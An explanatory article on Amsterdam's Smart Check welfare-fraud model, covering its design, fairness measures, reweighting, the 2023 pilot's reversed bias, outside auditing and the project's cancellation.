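From 2019 to 2023 Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city knew about failures elsewhere in the country, above all the child benefit scandal, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Amsterdam therefore chose a fairness measure, tested the model against it, corrected the model and tried it on real applicants before deciding whether to adopt it. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025), which the Pulitzer Center republished, describes the project. Most of the statistics come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

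### The design

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. By the city's own figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial review of welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

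The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features. An official can therefore see how much an applicant's assets raised the score, which would be very hard with Rotterdam's 500 trees. But the curves don't show which groups the model will wrongly flag, because that also depends on how common each feature is in each group and whether the labels are right.

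The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". This label covers more than fraud, and the city admitted that applying it was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56.

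### Sharing out the mistakes

Amsterdam decided to equalize the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Officials chose it because needless investigations can harm people, and they wanted each group to bear that burden in proportion to its size. They also considered the *false discovery rate*, the share of flags that are wrong (100% minus precision), but thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

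The false positive share is easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because a city needs to check only the people it flagged.

The two measures are related:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Equal shares therefore don't guarantee that honest applicants face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. For example, 60% of applicants in one group and 47% in another might need investigation, and the model might wrongly flag 16% of all applicants in each group. It would then wrongly flag 40% of the honest applicants in the first group and 30% in the second. The difference is small when few applicants in either group need investigation.

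### The first model under four measures

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing that needed investigating.

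The rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this comparison and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "investigation-worthy". Because these base rates differ, the model can look biased against one group by precision and against the other by error rates, as with COMPAS. But if staff labelled non-Dutch applications too readily, some flags counted as correct were mistakes, and the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants than these figures suggest.

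The city also tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

### Reweighting

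To correct the bias by nationality, the city *reweighted* the training data, making some past cases count more than others during training. To see how a common version of this method works, suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled investigation-worthy.

1. A model trained on these data will tend to give higher scores to people whose features are common among non-Western applicants.
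2. If the label had nothing to do with nationality, each group would have 50 people with it and 50 without.
3. Each case gets a weight equal to the expected number of such cases divided by the actual number:

| | Investigation-worthy | Not investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| Non-Western | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |

4. The weighted data now have the label equally often in both groups. The training program therefore gains less from using features that merely reveal nationality.

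Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights in the same directions. The method needs people's nationality only during training, so the finished model still didn't use it.

On the earlier applications, the reweighted model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the team could continue because the model was now fair.

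The reweighted model was fair by the measure and for the groups the city had chosen, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The likely reason is that the model came to rely more on features common among parents, though nobody has shown this. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because it hadn't included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

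### The pilot

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through Smart Check, this time with real consequences. A member of the enforcement staff checked each flagged application before anyone investigated it in full, and another employee made the final decision on benefits.

Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the first model's bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

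The city gives a more favourable account of the model's performance. Its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes a final evaluation in which Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The summary gives no figures, whereas Lighthouse Reports has published its data, so its account is easier to check. The city's evaluation was inconclusive on bias.

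In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure that the model didn't discriminate. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve it. The city council agreed to end the project the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### Why did the bias reverse?

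The threshold was probably too low, which would explain the extra investigations. In training data where about half the cases were labeled as needing investigation, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of new applications needed investigation, and they otherwise resembled the training cases, the same score would mean odds of about 0.096 to 1. The model would then be flagging people with as little as a 9% chance of needing investigation.

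Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it could have narrowed, widened or reversed the gaps between groups, depending on how each group's scores were distributed. The published results cover only one threshold, so they can't show which would have happened.

Population shift is another plausible cause. The training data covered only people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, but in the pilot the model scored everyone who applied. Reweighting corrected for the link between nationality and the label in the old data. If that link was weaker among new applicants, the correction could have been too strong and biased the model against Dutch applicants.

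Staff may also have labelled applications differently in the pilot, when their decisions affected real people, than in the earlier exercise. A flag counts as wrong if a staff member decides that the application needs no investigation, and the city admitted that such decisions were subjective. If staff were quicker to clear women than men with similar applications, the model would appear to flag women wrongly more often, even if it treated both sexes alike.

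Finally, some of the gaps may be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The relative difference is 22%, but the gap is only two percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. If the rates were 22% and 18%, the relative difference would be the same, but the gap would be four points, just above its margin of error of 3.9. So a relative difference of 22% could easily be due to chance unless wrong flags were common. With several groups to compare, it would not be surprising for chance to produce at least one gap of this size.

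Each of these explanations may be partly true, and group totals aren't enough to separate them. A longer pilot would have reduced the role of chance. To test the labels, the city could have had two staff members independently judge the same applications without knowing the applicants' sex or nationality.

### Must closing one gap widen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares Amsterdam's problem to whack-a-mole. It says that when groups have different base rates, reducing bias by one definition is mathematically guaranteed to increase it by another. That goes further than the impossibility theorems, which show only that an imperfect model can't close all the gaps at once.

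The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose better features allowed the city to halve the number of wrong flags and the number of missed cases in both groups:

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants | First model | With half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
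| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |

All four gaps shrink, although the base rates are still 60% and 47%. A perfect model would reduce the last three to zero and the first to about 13 points, the difference in base rates.

Amsterdam faced a trade-off because reweighting gives a model no new information about applicants. Reweighting can change which applicants the errors affect, but it can't be expected to remove many errors. Still, the wider gap for parents was not mathematically inevitable. The theorems concern different fairness measures applied to the same groups, and don't imply that treating nationalities more equally must hurt parents.

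### How outsiders checked the model

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data on the system. The newsroom had struggled to get such material elsewhere, but Amsterdam complied immediately. The city shared several versions of the model, so reporters could enter an invented applicant and see the score the model produced.

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists wrote tests instead. City officials ran them on the real data and sent back only totals. The totals were tables of correct and incorrect flags, with applicants grouped in eight ways, such as by gender, citizenship or parenthood. They covered the training and test data, the earlier applications and the pilot, and included results from the model before and after reweighting.

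This arrangement gave outsiders more than black-box access, but they still had to trust the city to run the tests honestly. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and its results largely matched internal reports the city had not written for publication.

More seriously, the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, so the model may have been trained on some of the new test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same broad conclusions. Small differences between groups in these data therefore deserve little weight.

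The totals also can't show how the model treated people who belong to two groups at once. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned before the pilot that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women. Testing for this would have required a separate table for each combination of groups, with fewer people in each table.

Even so, few public systems have received this much outside scrutiny. *Applied and Filtered* noted in August 2026 that independent evaluations of such systems in use were still relatively rare.

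### The caseworkers it was meant to replace

While testing the first model, the city measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The pilot model therefore ended up biased in the same directions. Nobody can say whether the model or the caseworkers were more biased during the pilot, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening and left nothing to compare it with.

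When Amsterdam stopped the project, it returned to a process that it knew was also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a choice. The city had already agreed with its local audit office that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's, in its October 2023 reply to a critical report by the office (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023).

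This is a good argument for examining caseworkers as closely as models, but a weaker one for Smart Check. The pilot gave little reason to think the model would make fairer decisions, and a city can try to reduce its caseworkers' bias without a model.

### The recipients' objections

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council called for the project to end. Its members argued that using features such as year of birth was discriminatory. They also objected to the lack of democratic control and thought that processing every applicant's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

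The city removed age and some other features but continued with the project. Its own data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte had all approved it. De Koning thought the council would never have accepted it, because its members were too afraid of another scandal.

Removing features addressed only one of the objections. A model with no measurable bias would still have used everyone's data to find a small number of faulty applications. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the caseworkers discriminated too, and said the council had always maintained this. Van der Vliet and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, burdensome paperwork and its own distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

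Elected politicians had little say until late in the project. City council members learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of development. According to Bagchi (2025), in *AVG Onderzoek*, the audit office found that the city's executive had not made the difficult decisions about whether to use certain algorithms, although these were political choices. The city responded by promising to submit high-risk algorithms to the executive for approval.

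### Since the pilot

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, told reporters in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

*Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a later study for the Dutch human rights institute, concludes that fairness measures and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. Under Dutch law, a neutral-looking rule that particularly disadvantages a protected group is legal only if it has a legitimate aim, is suitable and proportionate to that aim, and has no less intrusive alternative. Smart Check's disappointing performance therefore matters as well as its bias. If the model was no better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications, the city would struggle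 to justify even a modest disadvantage to women.

The public record of the project is still misleading. The Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still includes the city's pre-pilot claims that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.
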